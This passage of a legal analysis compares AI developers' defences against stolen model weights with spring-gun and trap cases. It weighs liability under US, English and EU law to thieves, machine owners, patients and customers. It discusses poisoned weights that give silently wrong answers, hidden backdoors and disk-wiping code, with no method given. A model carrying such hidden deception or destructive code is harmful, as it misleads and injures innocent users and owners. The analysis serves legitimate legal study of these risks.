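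Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, had taken old bottles and jars from the house before and came back for more. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun blew away much of his lower leg, and he spent 40 days in hospital. Briney testified that he was angry and tired of the break-ins but did not intend to injure anyone, though he could not explain why he had loaded the gun. A jury awarded Katko $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Iowa court upheld the award. It put human safety above property rights and stressed that the Brineys were not defending their home, since they lived miles away.

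A hidden device can make its owner a criminal even when the injury is much smaller. In *Police v. Tom Harrington* (1961), a Samoan High Court case, a family was annoyed that neighbours bathed in its reservoir. The son broke some bottles, scattered the glass on the path and covered it with leaves. A thirteen-year-old girl cut her foot on it. The son had told the police that when somebody was hurt, he would know who had been using the reservoir. The judge convicted him of assault because he had hidden the glass to injure whoever came. Two boys from the girl's family had watched him lay it, but the judge did not accept that as a warning.

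### What a device cannot do

The fullest explanation of why courts treat devices differently from guards came from two American law professors. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, started from what an owner may do in person. An owner who finds a harmless trespasser must normally ask the person to leave, and may then use only mild force. Deadly force is lawful only against a much more serious threat, and usually only to protect life. A device cannot follow these rules, for three reasons:

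- It cannot tell a thief from a lawful visitor.
- It cannot adjust its force to the threat.
- It cannot warn somebody just before it acts.

Bohlen and Burns accepted that some dangerous devices are lawful. Few owners can guard a large property day and night, and a barbed wire fence does only slightly more harm than a guard could lawfully do. A trespasser can see the fence in daylight and knows at night that there may be one, because such fences are common. This knowledge takes the place of a warning. An owner who uses an uncommon device must take reasonable steps to tell likely trespassers about it. Deliberate silence suggests that the owner wants to hurt them.

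For this reason they doubted that the common law contains Burrough's rule against doing indirectly what one may not do directly. The owner of a barbed wire fence breaks that rule constantly without being liable. They did accept the rule for deadly devices, however. A warning given in advance can replace one given on the spot, but it cannot justify shooting someone to protect property.

Two cases show how badly a deadly device can go wrong. A shopkeeper in Virginia wired a gun to his door, and it killed a policeman who was checking that the door was locked. A Missouri man rigged a gun to protect a soft drink stand holding less than six dollars' worth of goods, and it killed a seventeen-year-old burglar. Juries convicted the shopkeeper of murder and the Missouri man of manslaughter.

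Most American courts allowed a deadly device only if the victim was actually committing a crime that the owner could lawfully have killed to prevent, so the owner bore the risk of a mistake. A person who shoots someone in the reasonable but wrong belief that he is a dangerous burglar may have a defence, but the owner of a spring gun in *State v. Green* (1921) did not. Bohlen and Burns thought this was right, because a person at the scene might notice something that showed the intruder was harmless.

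Some courts interpreted "home" very broadly. Bohlen and Burns describe *United States v. Gilliam*, in which the judge counted a goose house as part of the owner's home. A copy of a model on a stranger's server would be much harder to include.

### The rule in the Restatements

American lawyers often rely on the Restatements, which set out the common law as a series of rules. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, writes them. The Restatements do not bind courts, but courts often adopt their rules. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1965, has two sections on protective devices.

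Section 84 covers devices that are neither intended nor likely to kill or cause serious bodily harm. An owner who uses one to keep people out is not liable to the intruder it hurts if:

1. a device of that kind is reasonably necessary to protect the property
2. using this particular device is reasonable in the circumstances
3. people customarily use such devices for that purpose, or the owner takes reasonable care to tell probable intruders about it

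Section 85 covers devices that are intended or likely to kill or cause serious harm. The owner escapes liability only if the intrusion was in fact one that the owner, if present, could lawfully have stopped by intentionally causing that harm. The Iowa judges relied on this rule in *Katko*. Section 85 does not mention warnings.

*Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026) announced in April that the American Law Institute had published the replacement, the volume of the *Restatement (Third)* on assault, battery and related torts. The ALI Adviser printed a 2020 draft of section 31, on mechanical devices, which keeps the requirements of necessity and of custom or notice. The draft also includes a test of whether the device is reasonably proportionate to the value of what the owner is protecting. The privilege does not cover a device that is intended or likely to cause serious bodily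 harm, so a deadly device would need some other justification, such as self-defence.

According to the contents list that the American Law Institute published, the draft's commentary also places most claims over mechanical devices under negligence, not intentional torts. This suggests that in most such cases a court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care, which the criteria below would help it decide.

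### Applying the cases to a stolen model

**Notice.** A warning has to tell people about the device. The Brineys' signs only told people not to enter, and a licence that only forbids copying gives no more warning than they did. The warning does not have to explain how the defence works. The owner of the wood in *Ilott* did not have to reveal where the wires were, and a developer can announce that its weights will not run on unapproved machines without describing the lock. After *Harrington*, a developer should not count on rumours among engineers or a footnote in a research paper to give notice.

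Some warnings are too vague to be useful. The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Consultation Paper on Occupiers' Liability* (1993) explains that Irish courts accept a warning to an invited visitor, such as a customer, only if it allows a careful person to avoid the danger. A warning that some answers from an unauthorised copy are false fails that test for anybody who must use the copy, because they can't tell which answers are false. The warning is enough for a thief, who can avoid the danger by not stealing the model.

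**Custom.** Software companies have used licence keys and encryption for decades, so a thief expects a lock even if nobody has mentioned one. An alarm file is nearly as familiar to anyone who breaks into company networks. Wrong answers are less customary, but a competent distiller has good reason to expect them since the joint advisory of September 2026 publicly recommended altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That expectation is close to the common knowledge that Bohlen and Burns accept in place of a warning, though one advisory does not make a custom. The advisory concerned answers from a company's own service, so it gives a thief no reason to expect poisoned weights. There is no custom of putting disk-wiping code in models.

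**Purpose.** *Bird* suggests a practical test of whether the defence would still be worth having if every thief knew about it. A lock passes because publicity makes it more effective. Publicity might also help an owner of poisoned weights, because buyers would be wary of stolen copies. But an owner who keeps the poison secret to waste a rival's time has the same reason for silence as Holbrook did.

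Statements by the developer's staff about the defence will be evidence of its purpose. The householder's remark about his plain wire fence helped him in *Quigley*, while Briney's remark that he was angry did not help him. An employee's email proposing to "teach them a lesson" would look just as bad as Briney's remark.

Defences differ in how much harm they can do. A lock that stops a stolen model from running leaves the thief no worse off than before the theft. Wiping the thief's disk could destroy years of unrelated work, and could injure somebody if the machine runs medical equipment. If the defence makes the model give wrong answers, the damage depends on the question. Bad poetry harms nobody, but a general-purpose model will sooner or later answer questions about drugs, and the model's owner can foresee this.

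**Ability to discriminate.** A lock checks for a key or a chip and cannot tell whether the user is a thief, so it will sometimes stop a paying customer, who can then complain. If a defence makes the model give wrong answers without warning, the customer will not know to complain. Honest people rarely set off alarm files.

Destructive code is the active defence most like a trap. Bohlen and Burns noted that a householder can reduce the danger of a spring gun by setting it only at night, when honest visitors are unlikely, but a developer cannot control when the code will run or on whose machine. An investigator who recovers a stolen file and loads it to find out what it is would be in much the same position as the policeman at the shop door.

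An active defence can be compared to an employee of the developer standing beside the thief's computer. The employee could certainly refuse to type in the key, and could probably lie to the thief, as a householder may lie to a burglar about where the silver is. But the employee could not lawfully give a false drug dose to someone who was likely to use it, or erase the thief's disk.

Erasing only the stolen weights is a harder question, because an owner may sometimes take property back by force. The American Law Institute's newer text largely confines that right to "fresh pursuit", and a copy that starts up on a foreign server three months later is well outside that limit. The Institute's earlier *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 100* leaves open two other justifications a developer might rely on: using force to stop another person from destroying the owner's goods while that person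 holds them, and using moderate force to make a person give up goods that the owner cannot otherwise get back.

The harm a device is likely to cause matters more than the other criteria. Notice or custom cannot justify a device that is likely to cause serious injury, and hiding a device hardly matters if it is harmless. In cases between these, the outcome depends on notice and purpose.

| Defence | Closest case | Result | Main reason |
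|---|---|---|---|
| Announced lock | Barbed wire in *Quigley* | Deterrent | Thieves know about it, and it only stops the model from working |
| Unannounced lock | A locked door | Not a trap | It injures nobody, so hiding it does little harm. A lock that secretly makes the model less accurate should be treated as silent wrong answers |
| Silent wrong answers | Hidden glass in *Harrington* | Probably a trap if the answers are false and could hurt someone | The defence depends on the user not noticing. A public warning and vague answers instead of false ones make it easier to defend |
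| Decoy that only raises an alarm | None needed | Not a trap | The thief gets a worthless file and suffers no other harm |
| Decoy with a backdoor or destructive code | Baited traps in *Townsend* | Trap | The developer lures the thief to the thing that does the harm |
| Destructive code in real weights | Shotgun in *Katko*, poisoned meal in *Johnson* | Trap, even if announced | It may do serious harm, cannot tell whose machine it is on, and does what the owner could not do by hand |

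### Losing data instead of a leg

The main weakness of the spring-gun analogy is that most of these cases involved bodily injury, while a thief who loads a poisoned model usually loses time, money or files. Courts forbid spring guns because life and limb matter more than property, and that reason does not apply when both sides have only property at stake. The Restatement sections on devices do not apply either, because they excuse torts such as battery and assault, and deleting a file is neither.

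American law has a more generous rule for damage to goods. Under section 260 of the *Restatement (Second)*, an owner may damage another person's belongings if this is, or reasonably seems, necessary to protect the owner's property and the harm is not unreasonable compared with the harm threatened. A developer could make a good case under this rule, since its model is worth far more than the thief's computer.

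The argument is weak on necessity. A thief will probably have made several copies of a valuable file, and wiping one disk leaves the others intact. Once the thief has the weights, destroying the disk looks more like punishment than protection. Bohlen and Burns were scathing about the idea that a private person may punish someone before any trial. The machine may also belong to someone who stole nothing, and the next section covers that person's claim.

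The animal cases are better precedents on this point because they concern loss of property. The landowners lost in *Townsend* and *Johnson*, but English judges disagreed about dogs. In *Deane v Clayton* (1817), where a dog ran onto a spike while chasing a hare, the judges divided equally and gave no judgment. In *Jordin v Crump* (1841), a landowner who had put up notices about his dog spears won. A court might have less sympathy for a person who planned a theft, since hens and dogs do not choose to trespass.

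*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) considers what *Katko* might mean for machines that guard buildings. A security robot is a much easier case than a stolen model, because it stays on the owner's premises and can hurt people in the way a gun does. The spring-gun cases give better guidance about destructive code than about wrong answers, because the code does immediate damage to whoever sets it off, while wrong answers do no damage until somebody believes them.

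### Can the thief sue?

A thief can win a lawsuit against his victim. Katko did, even though he had pleaded guilty to a minor theft charge over the same break-in.

English law on the point comes mainly from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Revill v Newbery* (1995). William Newbery, who was 76, slept in his allotment shed to protect his belongings from thieves and vandals. At about two in the morning, Mark Revill and another man tried to break in. Newbery pushed the barrel of a shotgun through a small hole in the door and fired without being able to see out, hitting Revill in the arm and chest from about five feet away. A criminal court acquitted Newbery of wounding. Revill pleaded guilty to his own offences and then sued Newbery for damages.

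Newbery raised the illegality defence, arguing that the courts should not help a man who had been injured while committing a crime. The judges rejected it. Lord Justice Neill said that Parliament had decided, in the Occupiers' Liability Act 1984, that an occupier "cannot treat a burglar as an outlaw". Lord Justice Millett pointed out that an illegality defence would protect the owner however extreme the violence was. The law already gave owners enough protection by allowing reasonable force.

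Revill still lost most of his damages because of his crime. The trial judge found him two-thirds to blame, since he had decided at leisure to commit a burglary while Newbery was elderly and frightened. Revill received £4,033, and Newbery won £400 on a counterclaim for shock and distress. A developer would have a weaker excuse than Newbery in one respect, because it would not be half asleep and terrified when it designed its defence. The judges also counted it against Newbery that he was carrying out a plan he had made in advance.

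Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a person convicted of an imprisonable offence needs the court's permission to sue for an assault that happened on the same occasion. The UK Supreme Court replaced the old illegality rules in *Patel v Mirza* (2016), and judges now weigh the purpose of the law that the claimant broke, other public policies, and whether refusing the claim would be proportionate. Under that test, a thief might be allowed to claim for unrelated family photographs deleted by a wiping routine, but almost certainly not for poor answers from the stolen model.

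American courts differ on how a plaintiff's own wrongdoing affects a claim. Katko recovered in full because a victim's own fault traditionally does not reduce the damages for an intentional tort. The Third Restatement has a section on comparing both sides' fault in such cases. New York is harsher on plaintiffs. In 1984 its highest court rejected a claim by a fifteen-year-old injured while making a pipe bomb. Where a state bars claims arising from the plaintiff's serious crime, a model thief will probably lose before the court reaches the question of traps.

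The type of loss matters as much as the thief's guilt:

- **The model will not run.** The thief had no right to use it, so there is nothing to compensate.
- **The answers are wrong.** The thief might claim the cost of a failed product, but would have to argue that the developer owed a duty to give accurate answers to someone who stole them. This is a poor claim unless the answers caused an injury.
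- **The code destroyed other files.** This is the thief's best claim, because the thief owned those files and they had nothing to do with the theft.

A thief could not recover for lost files under the Occupiers' Liability Act, which covers injuries on the occupier's premises and excludes damage to property under section 1(8). The thief would have to sue for negligence or deliberate interference with goods, and the result might depend on how an English court interpreted *Revill* outside its original setting.

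Few thieves will sue, and a state hacking group will not sue at all. Thieves who sued would have to identify themselves, admit that they had the weights, and face a counterclaim for the value of the model, which would far exceed the £400 that Newbery received.

The more likely plaintiff is someone who denies being a thief. The family in *Harrington* had always claimed a right to use the reservoir, and many disputes over models will be similar. A former customer may think its licence is still in force, or an engineer may claim to own part of the work. A company accused of distillation may say that it bought its answers fairly and at most broke a term of service. If the accusation is wrong, the developer loses its best argument, which is that the plaintiff is a thief. Even if the company did break the terms, a court will probably see it as closer to Bird than to Katko. A developer can improve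 its position by stating in the terms of service that it may limit or alter answers when it suspects distillation, which gives notice to the people the defence is aimed at.

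## When harm to an innocent third party creates liability

A thief's crime counts against him if he sues the developer. An innocent third party has committed no crime, so arguments that work against a thief often fail against, for example, a hospital that has never heard of the model. The hospital's damages cannot be reduced for its own fault, as Revill's were, and it did not ignore a warning. The developer needs other defences, such as that it was lawfully defending its property, that the thief caused the harm, that courts do not compensate this kind of loss, or that a contract excludes the claim.

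### The machine owner

The owner of a hijacked machine has the simplest claim if the developer designed the defence to damage machines. Suppose a thief runs a stolen model on a medical school's server, and a hidden routine wipes the disk. In American law, deliberately interfering with someone else's belongings is *trespass to chattels*, or *conversion* if the interference is serious enough that the defendant should pay their full value. The school has to show that the developer meant to interfere with the disk, but not that the developer knew whose disk it was, because a mistake about ownership is no defence to either tort. The school also does not have to prove $5,000 in losses, as it might under the CFAA.

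A developer that meant to harm only the thief may still be liable for harming a third party. Under the doctrine of *transferred intent*, a person who aims at one victim and hits another is as liable as if they had hit the intended victim. In *Talmage v. Smith* (1894), a Michigan man threw a stick at one of several boys on the roof of his shed, hit another in the eye and had to pay the injured boy. American courts apply the doctrine to a short list of intentional torts, which includes trespass to chattels.

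The developer is less likely to be liable if it could lawfully have used the same force against the thief, since there is then no wrongful intent to transfer to the third party. Under section 75 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, people who injure a bystander while defending themselves are liable only if they realised, or should have realised, that they were creating an unreasonable risk to others. A woman who shoots at an armed attacker in an apparently empty car park and hits a man asleep in a van is probably not liable to him, but she probably would be liable if she hit a bystander while firing across a crowded railway platform.

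Destructive code would be hard to bring within this rule. Section 75 is about protecting people, and courts allow much less force in defence of property. A developer also has months to decide, while the woman in the car park has only a second or two. Its security staff know that thieves run models on other people's machines, so it would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect a bystander.

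Companies that attack computers for the government face similar claims. *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Olsen, Geltzer et al., 2026) warns defence contractors that innocent third parties might sue them for property damage, negligence or trespass. A contractor that follows government instructions at every step may share the government's immunity, and an agency can sometimes agree to cover losses from "unusually hazardous" work. A developer acting on its own has neither protection.

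### Necessity and the damaged dock

*Private necessity* allows a person to use or damage someone else's property to prevent a greater loss. The best-known American case on who pays for the damage is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910). In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. By ten at night the wind had reached 50 miles an hour, and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each rope as it wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage.

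The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently. The shipowner still had to pay, because it had deliberately saved its own, more valuable property at the dock owner's expense. The judges said the shipowner would have owed nothing if the ropes had parted by accident, without anyone's negligence, and the ship had drifted into another dock.

A developer that wiped the medical school's disk could argue that it was saving a model worth billions, but under *Vincent* it would have to pay for the disk even if a court accepted that argument. A developer whose lock crashes a server because of a bug that nobody could have caught is more like the owner of the drifting ship, who would not be liable.

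The developer could draw one argument from the opinion. The court said it was not dealing with a case where the plaintiff's own property was the danger and had to be destroyed. The developer might say that the school's server became such a danger once it held the stolen weights. But the danger is the stolen copy, and wiping the school's research as well does not help remove it.

Two judges dissented because they thought a dock owner who contracts to take in ships accepts the risk of storms. A medical school has made no contract with the developer, so it would probably win even on the dissenters' reasoning.

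English law is less clear on whether someone who causes necessary damage must pay for it. In *Rigby v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985), police fired a canister of CS gas into a gunsmith's shop to drive out a dangerous intruder, and the shop burned down. Necessity was a defence to trespass, but the police were liable in negligence because they had no firefighting equipment ready. An English court might therefore ask what precautions the developer took to protect the owners of hijacked machines, and a developer whose wiping routine never checks where it is running would look careless.

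### Whether the theft breaks the chain

The developer usually does not intend to hurt the people who use a stolen model or rely on its answers, so those people's main claim is in negligence. The developer will argue that the thief's crime broke the chain of causation.

*Clark v Chambers* (1878) is the closest English precedent for an active defence that injures a third party after someone else has moved it. Chambers unlawfully put a barrier armed with spikes across a road. Somebody else moved part of it onto the footpath, where Clark walked into it in the dark and a spike injured his eye. Chambers was held liable even though he had not moved it. Similarly, a developer may poison its weights to protect them, and a thief may then steal them and use them in a way that harms a third party.

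The developer could distinguish the case on two grounds. First, Chambers had no right to block the road, whereas a developer may keep what it likes on its own server. Second, the person who moved the barrier may have wanted only to clear the way, whereas a model thief commits a serious crime. The first ground is weaker if the altered weights amount to a trap, because the developer has then done something wrongful before the theft.

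American law is more favourable to the injured person on the second ground. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the risk of that crime is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless. If hiding wrong answers in the weights is careless, the risk of theft is one of the reasons, so the theft would not be a defence.

The theft is only the first step, however. In the clinic example, a reseller, the clinic and a doctor all come between the thief and the patient. The patient has to show that harm of this general kind was foreseeable, but not that anyone could have predicted each step. The developer would argue that the doctor should have checked the dose. A careless doctor will often have to pay part of the damages, but ordinary carelessness by a later person rarely excuses an earlier one, and a developer who has made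 wrong answers hard to spot has a weak case for blaming a doctor who missed one.

### Failing to guard the weights

A developer that installs no active defence might guard its weights so badly that a thief steals them and uses them to hurt people. English courts have mostly refused to hold careless owners liable for what thieves do.

In *Topp v London Country Bus (South West) Ltd* (1993), the Court of Appeal held that a bus company owed no duty of care to Jacqueline Topp, who was killed by a thief driving one of its minibuses. A driver had left the minibus unlocked in a lay-by near a pub with the key in the ignition, as the company's drivers usually did. The next driver was ill and nobody collected it, although the depot knew it was there. Late at night someone stole it and, within minutes, hit Topp as she cycled home from work. The judges could not distinguish the case from an earlier one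 in which a thief took one of about 35 buses standing unguarded in an open bus station.

In *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987), vandals got into a disused cinema that a retailer had bought in Dunfermline and started a fire, which damaged a café and left a church so unsafe that it had to be demolished. The House of Lords held that the retailer was not liable. Nobody had told it about the vandals, the cinema contained nothing inherently dangerous, and probably only a round-the-clock guard would have prevented the fire.

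Neither case protects an AI developer completely. Unlike the owner in *Littlewoods*, a developer of leading models knows that thieves may target it, because government agencies have publicly warned it. Lord Goff, one of the judges in that case, also described an exception for owners who create a source of danger that outsiders are likely to interfere with. His example was a man who stores fireworks for the village display in an unlocked shed, where boys find them and burn down the house next door.

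The result may therefore depend on whether a court thinks weights are more like a bus or fireworks. A customer-service model is much closer to a bus. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that one of its models found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers, and a court could reasonably compare that model to fireworks.

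English judges have not been entirely consistent about liability for damage done by stolen buses. In 1982 the Court of Appeal made London Transport pay a journalist £562 for such damage, but did not require the company to fit locks to every bus, according to Commercial Motor's *Key decision for LT* (1982).

In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida went further than the English cases. Robert Stevens died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax that someone had posted to a newspaper company in Florida. His widow alleged that it came from an army laboratory or a private research institute with poor security, and that samples had been missing from the army laboratory since 1992. The defendants replied that they owed no duty to a stranger whom a criminal had killed. The court held that anybody who chooses to work with such material must take reasonable care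 to stop outsiders from getting it. It treated poor security as part of the act of handling anthrax, rather than as a failure to help. The ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead, and the widow still had to prove causation.

Ramakrishnan uses this case to argue that American negligence law covers a developer whose poor security lets an insider steal a dangerous model and kill people with it. Courts sometimes excuse defendants from liability for crimes by outsiders, but often refuse to when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and highly foreseeable. The argument is persuasive for mass killing but much weaker for a thief who uses a stolen model to write spam.

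An active defence changes the English analysis because the courts distinguish between making matters worse and failing to protect people. In the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police attended a crash on black ice, put up a warning sign, took it down again and left. Less than half an hour later another car skidded on the ice, and two men died. The police were not liable because they had failed to protect road users without making the road more dangerous than they had found it. The judges contrasted this with a case in which a fire brigade had to pay because its firefighters had made matters worse by turning off a working sprinkler system, and the building burned down.

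Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that English law, which generally does not hold people liable for failing to protect others from a third party, makes exceptions for those who have taken on responsibility for protecting someone or who have special control over the danger. The developer's control ends when the thief copies the file, so a developer that loses an unaltered model can argue that it only failed to protect the public from a thief. If the developer has altered the model to give wrong doses, its conduct is much more like turning off the sprinklers during a fire and making the damage worse.

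Doing nothing also carries legal risk. According to Lawfare, American courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If model locks become standard, someone harmed by a stolen model may argue that the developer was negligent not to use one. A lock that makes the model fail obviously is a good defence against that claim, and it does not create a new claim by misleading the user.

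### The affected person

A patient who takes the wrong dose has a physical injury, which courts compensate more readily than any other kind of loss. The patient could claim in negligence, but section 310 of the *Restatement (Second)* may offer a better basis if the developer falsified the answers on purpose. Under that section, someone who knowingly makes a false statement that is likely to lead others to act dangerously is liable for the resulting physical harm, even to a person who never heard the statement. The patient in the example never saw the chatbot, but would still be covered because the clinic relied on it.

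The developer would argue that it made no statement to anyone. That is a reasonable argument when stolen weights generate new text on a machine the developer has never seen, but a poor one when the false answers come from the developer's own server, including those that a distiller passes straight on to its customers.

The harder problem for the patient is proving that the defence caused the wrong answer, because ordinary models also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the clean model gets 2% of dosing questions wrong and the poisoned version gets 10% wrong. For every ten wrong answers from the poisoned version, about two would have occurred anyway and eight are due to the poison. There is then an 80% chance that the poison hurt this patient. In general:

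*chance that the defence caused the error = (poisoned error rate − clean error rate) ÷ poisoned error rate*

A plaintiff normally has to show a more than 50% chance that the poison caused the error. When error rates are the only evidence, the poison must therefore have more than doubled the rate. If it raised the rate from 5% to 8%, the chance is only 37.5% and the patient loses. An expert might find better evidence by putting the same question to the clean model or by looking for the trigger that the developer planted.

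American judges sometimes relax the ordinary test for causation. Ramakrishnan describes *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court said that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury could infer that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan adds that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. An internal document describing how the poisoned weights give wrong answers about medicine would be very strong evidence of carelessness.

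### The unknowing user and financial loss

An unknowing user is more likely to lose money than to be injured, which makes a negligence claim much weaker. Courts in both countries usually refuse compensation in negligence for *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the plaintiff or damage to the plaintiff's property.

*Spartan Steel & Alloys v Martin* (1973) shows which losses a careless party must pay for under English law. Workmen carelessly cut a power cable, and a factory had to stop. The owner recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not £1,767 for the profit on four more batches that it could have made if the power had stayed on. The judges worried partly about the number of claims, since one broken cable can cost thousands of businesses a little money each. Disabling a stolen model that has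 spread across the internet can do the same.

Suppose a small firm subscribes to a cheap chatbot built on stolen, poisoned weights, and the chatbot misprices its stock, causing a pure economic loss of $50,000. The firm could try to invoke the exception for careless advice, but English courts generally require the adviser to have taken responsibility towards the person who relied on it, and American courts generally require the adviser to have meant the information for that person or for a limited group. A developer that does not know the firm exists has done neither. The firm can sue the seller, but the seller may be hard to find.

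The case is even simpler if a lock makes the chatbot stop working. A person who unknowingly buys a stolen car has to give it back and can claim compensation only from the seller. A firm that loses a model it never had a right to use is in much the same position.

Deliberately false answers are riskier for the developer than careless ones, because the limits on liability for pure economic loss mostly do not apply to fraud. In American law, someone who makes a fraudulent statement may be liable to anyone they had reason to expect would rely on it. If a distiller relays answers to its own customers, the developer can easily foresee that those customers will rely on them, particularly once it has noticed the relaying. Vague answers avoid this risk because they are not false.

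The rule on financial loss is less of an obstacle for machine owners. Courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property, but an owner who can show deliberate interference does not need to rely on negligence.

### The mistaken customer and the contract

A paying customer is the only third party who has a contract with the developer, and contract law compensates lost profits. If a model lock wrongly stops a customer's ordering system, the customer can claim the profits lost on missed orders, provided that the developer broke the contract and could have expected the loss.

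It also helps the developer, because the contract will probably limit that claim. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month for a model and loses $300,000 in two days when the lock stops the model. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, the company gets at most $120,000. American courts usually enforce such caps between businesses, though many will not apply them to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. A developer whose lock misfires has at worst been careless, but one that secretly gives a customer false answers has acted deliberately, even if it wrongly believed that the customer was a distiller.

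English law sets firmer limits. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the term is reasonable. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers similar protection. A business also cannot exclude liability for its own fraud in making the contract. A clause that openly reserves the right to suspend an account during an investigation would probably be reasonable, but one that lets the developer give the customer false answers at its discretion would be much harder to defend.

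As with hidden disabling code, the clause has to cover what the defence does. A developer might be able to argue that the terms cover degraded answers, but it would first have to admit in court that it had secretly degraded the answers of a customer who had done nothing wrong.

A contract also binds only the people who made it. The cap the company agreed to does not apply to its customers, and a hospital cannot sign away its patients' claims. A developer can ask the hospital to promise to cover any damages a patient wins, but the developer still has to answer the patient's claim.

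### Strict liability in the United States

Some lawyers want AI developers to be liable for harm without proof of fault. In July 2026, Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argued for extending the rule on unusually dangerous activities to advanced AI. Ramakrishnan objects that such a general rule goes too far. A model that is excellent at teaching programming might teach a novice enough to break into a crypto wallet, and few courts would hold the developer liable for that.

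Strict liability also fits poisoned weights badly, because courts developed it mainly for activities that remain dangerous however careful people are. A developer can remove the danger of poisoned weights by not poisoning them, so negligence law is enough.

Product liability is a more promising claim for some third parties. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, but a federal court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was a product. Product liability applies only to businesses that sell or distribute the product. Ramakrishnan concludes that it does not cover weights stolen from the developer's own storage, because the developer never distributed them. In that case, the third party's main remaining claim is negligence.

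That reasoning is weaker if the thief copied the model from a customer. The developer distributed that copy with the defence already in it, and American product liability law covers bystanders as well as buyers. A developer that ships a model with a hidden backdoor to 500 customers has distributed 500 copies of a possibly defective product, even if one is later stolen.

### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the product liability rules of 1985 and expressly includes software. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to models that reached the market earlier. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum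 to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed in May.

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. The definitions are:

- **Making available on the market:** any supply for distribution, consumption or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.
- **Placing on the market:** the first time that this happens.
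- **Putting into service:** the first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed the product on the market before.

If a thief copies an unreleased model from the developer's server and sells access to it in Germany, the thief has placed it on the market, not the developer. The exemption depends on what the manufacturer itself did, so the developer should escape liability. Theft before sale is a standard example of what the equivalent exemption in the 1985 rules was meant to cover.

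A claimant has a better argument if the developer already sells the same model in the EU. Much then depends on whether "the product" means the model or the particular copy. For cars, it means the particular car, so one stolen from the factory does not count as sold by the manufacturer. Software has no separate physical items, so a claimant could argue that the developer placed the model on the market when it sold the first licence. Reading "the product" as the particular copy is more convincing, because the exemption is meant to protect manufacturers who did not choose to supply the thing that caused the harm. No court has yet had to decide the question.

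The exemption probably fails if the thief copied the weights from a customer in the EU, because the developer supplied that copy. The developer also cannot avoid liability by blaming the thief, since a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability where a defect also caused the damage. The developer might still argue that the thief's changes created the defect, but that argument would fail if the harm came from a backdoor that was there from the start.

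Under the directive, a company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so a small French firm that unknowingly builds a medical chatbot on stolen, poisoned weights could have to pay an injured patient even though it was not at fault. The directive would let the firm recover the money only from another business that is also liable under it, and the developer may not be.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

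| Loss | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient takes a wrong dose and falls ill | Yes, including for medically recognised psychological harm |
| A student's family photographs disappear when a defence wipes a home computer | Yes, because the student did not use the data professionally |
| A hospital loses its patient records | No, because the hospital is not an individual and the data are professional |
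| A freelance designer loses client files | No, because the data are professional |
| A shop loses orders while its model is locked | No, because there is no damage of a kind that the directive covers |

All of these claims still depend on the developer having supplied the copy. The directive therefore adds most when a defence is wrongly triggered against a legitimate customer. If a defence built into a licensed model does this and injures a patient, the developer cannot rely on its contract, because member states must not allow contracts to limit the injured person's claim.

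The directive also makes it harder for developers to keep their defences secret. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules would help claimants who struggle to tell poison from ordinary error.

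People sue under national law, not the directive itself, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with it, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. In general they may not make the rules stricter or looser, so the meaning of "placed on the market" should not vary from country to country, though the date the rules take effect might. A directive binds governments, not private companies, so a person in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely on it directly against a developer. National claims based on fault continue alongside the new rules. A French or German patient whose claim under the new rules fails because the developer never supplied the stolen copy could still argue that poisoning it was negligent.

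The directive does not apply in the UK. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives a similar defence to a producer who never supplied the product, and it is doubtful whether software delivered over the internet counts as a product under that Act. An English patient would therefore have to rely mainly on negligence.

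## Earlier anti-copying measures that harmed innocent users

Software and hardware makers have built defences against copying for decades, and several of those defences harmed people who had copied nothing. Some victims were paying customers, and others had unknowingly bought counterfeits. These incidents give developers some idea of what to expect from an active defence in a model, although stolen weights would be harder to fix than a faulty disc or driver.

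### Sony BMG's hidden software

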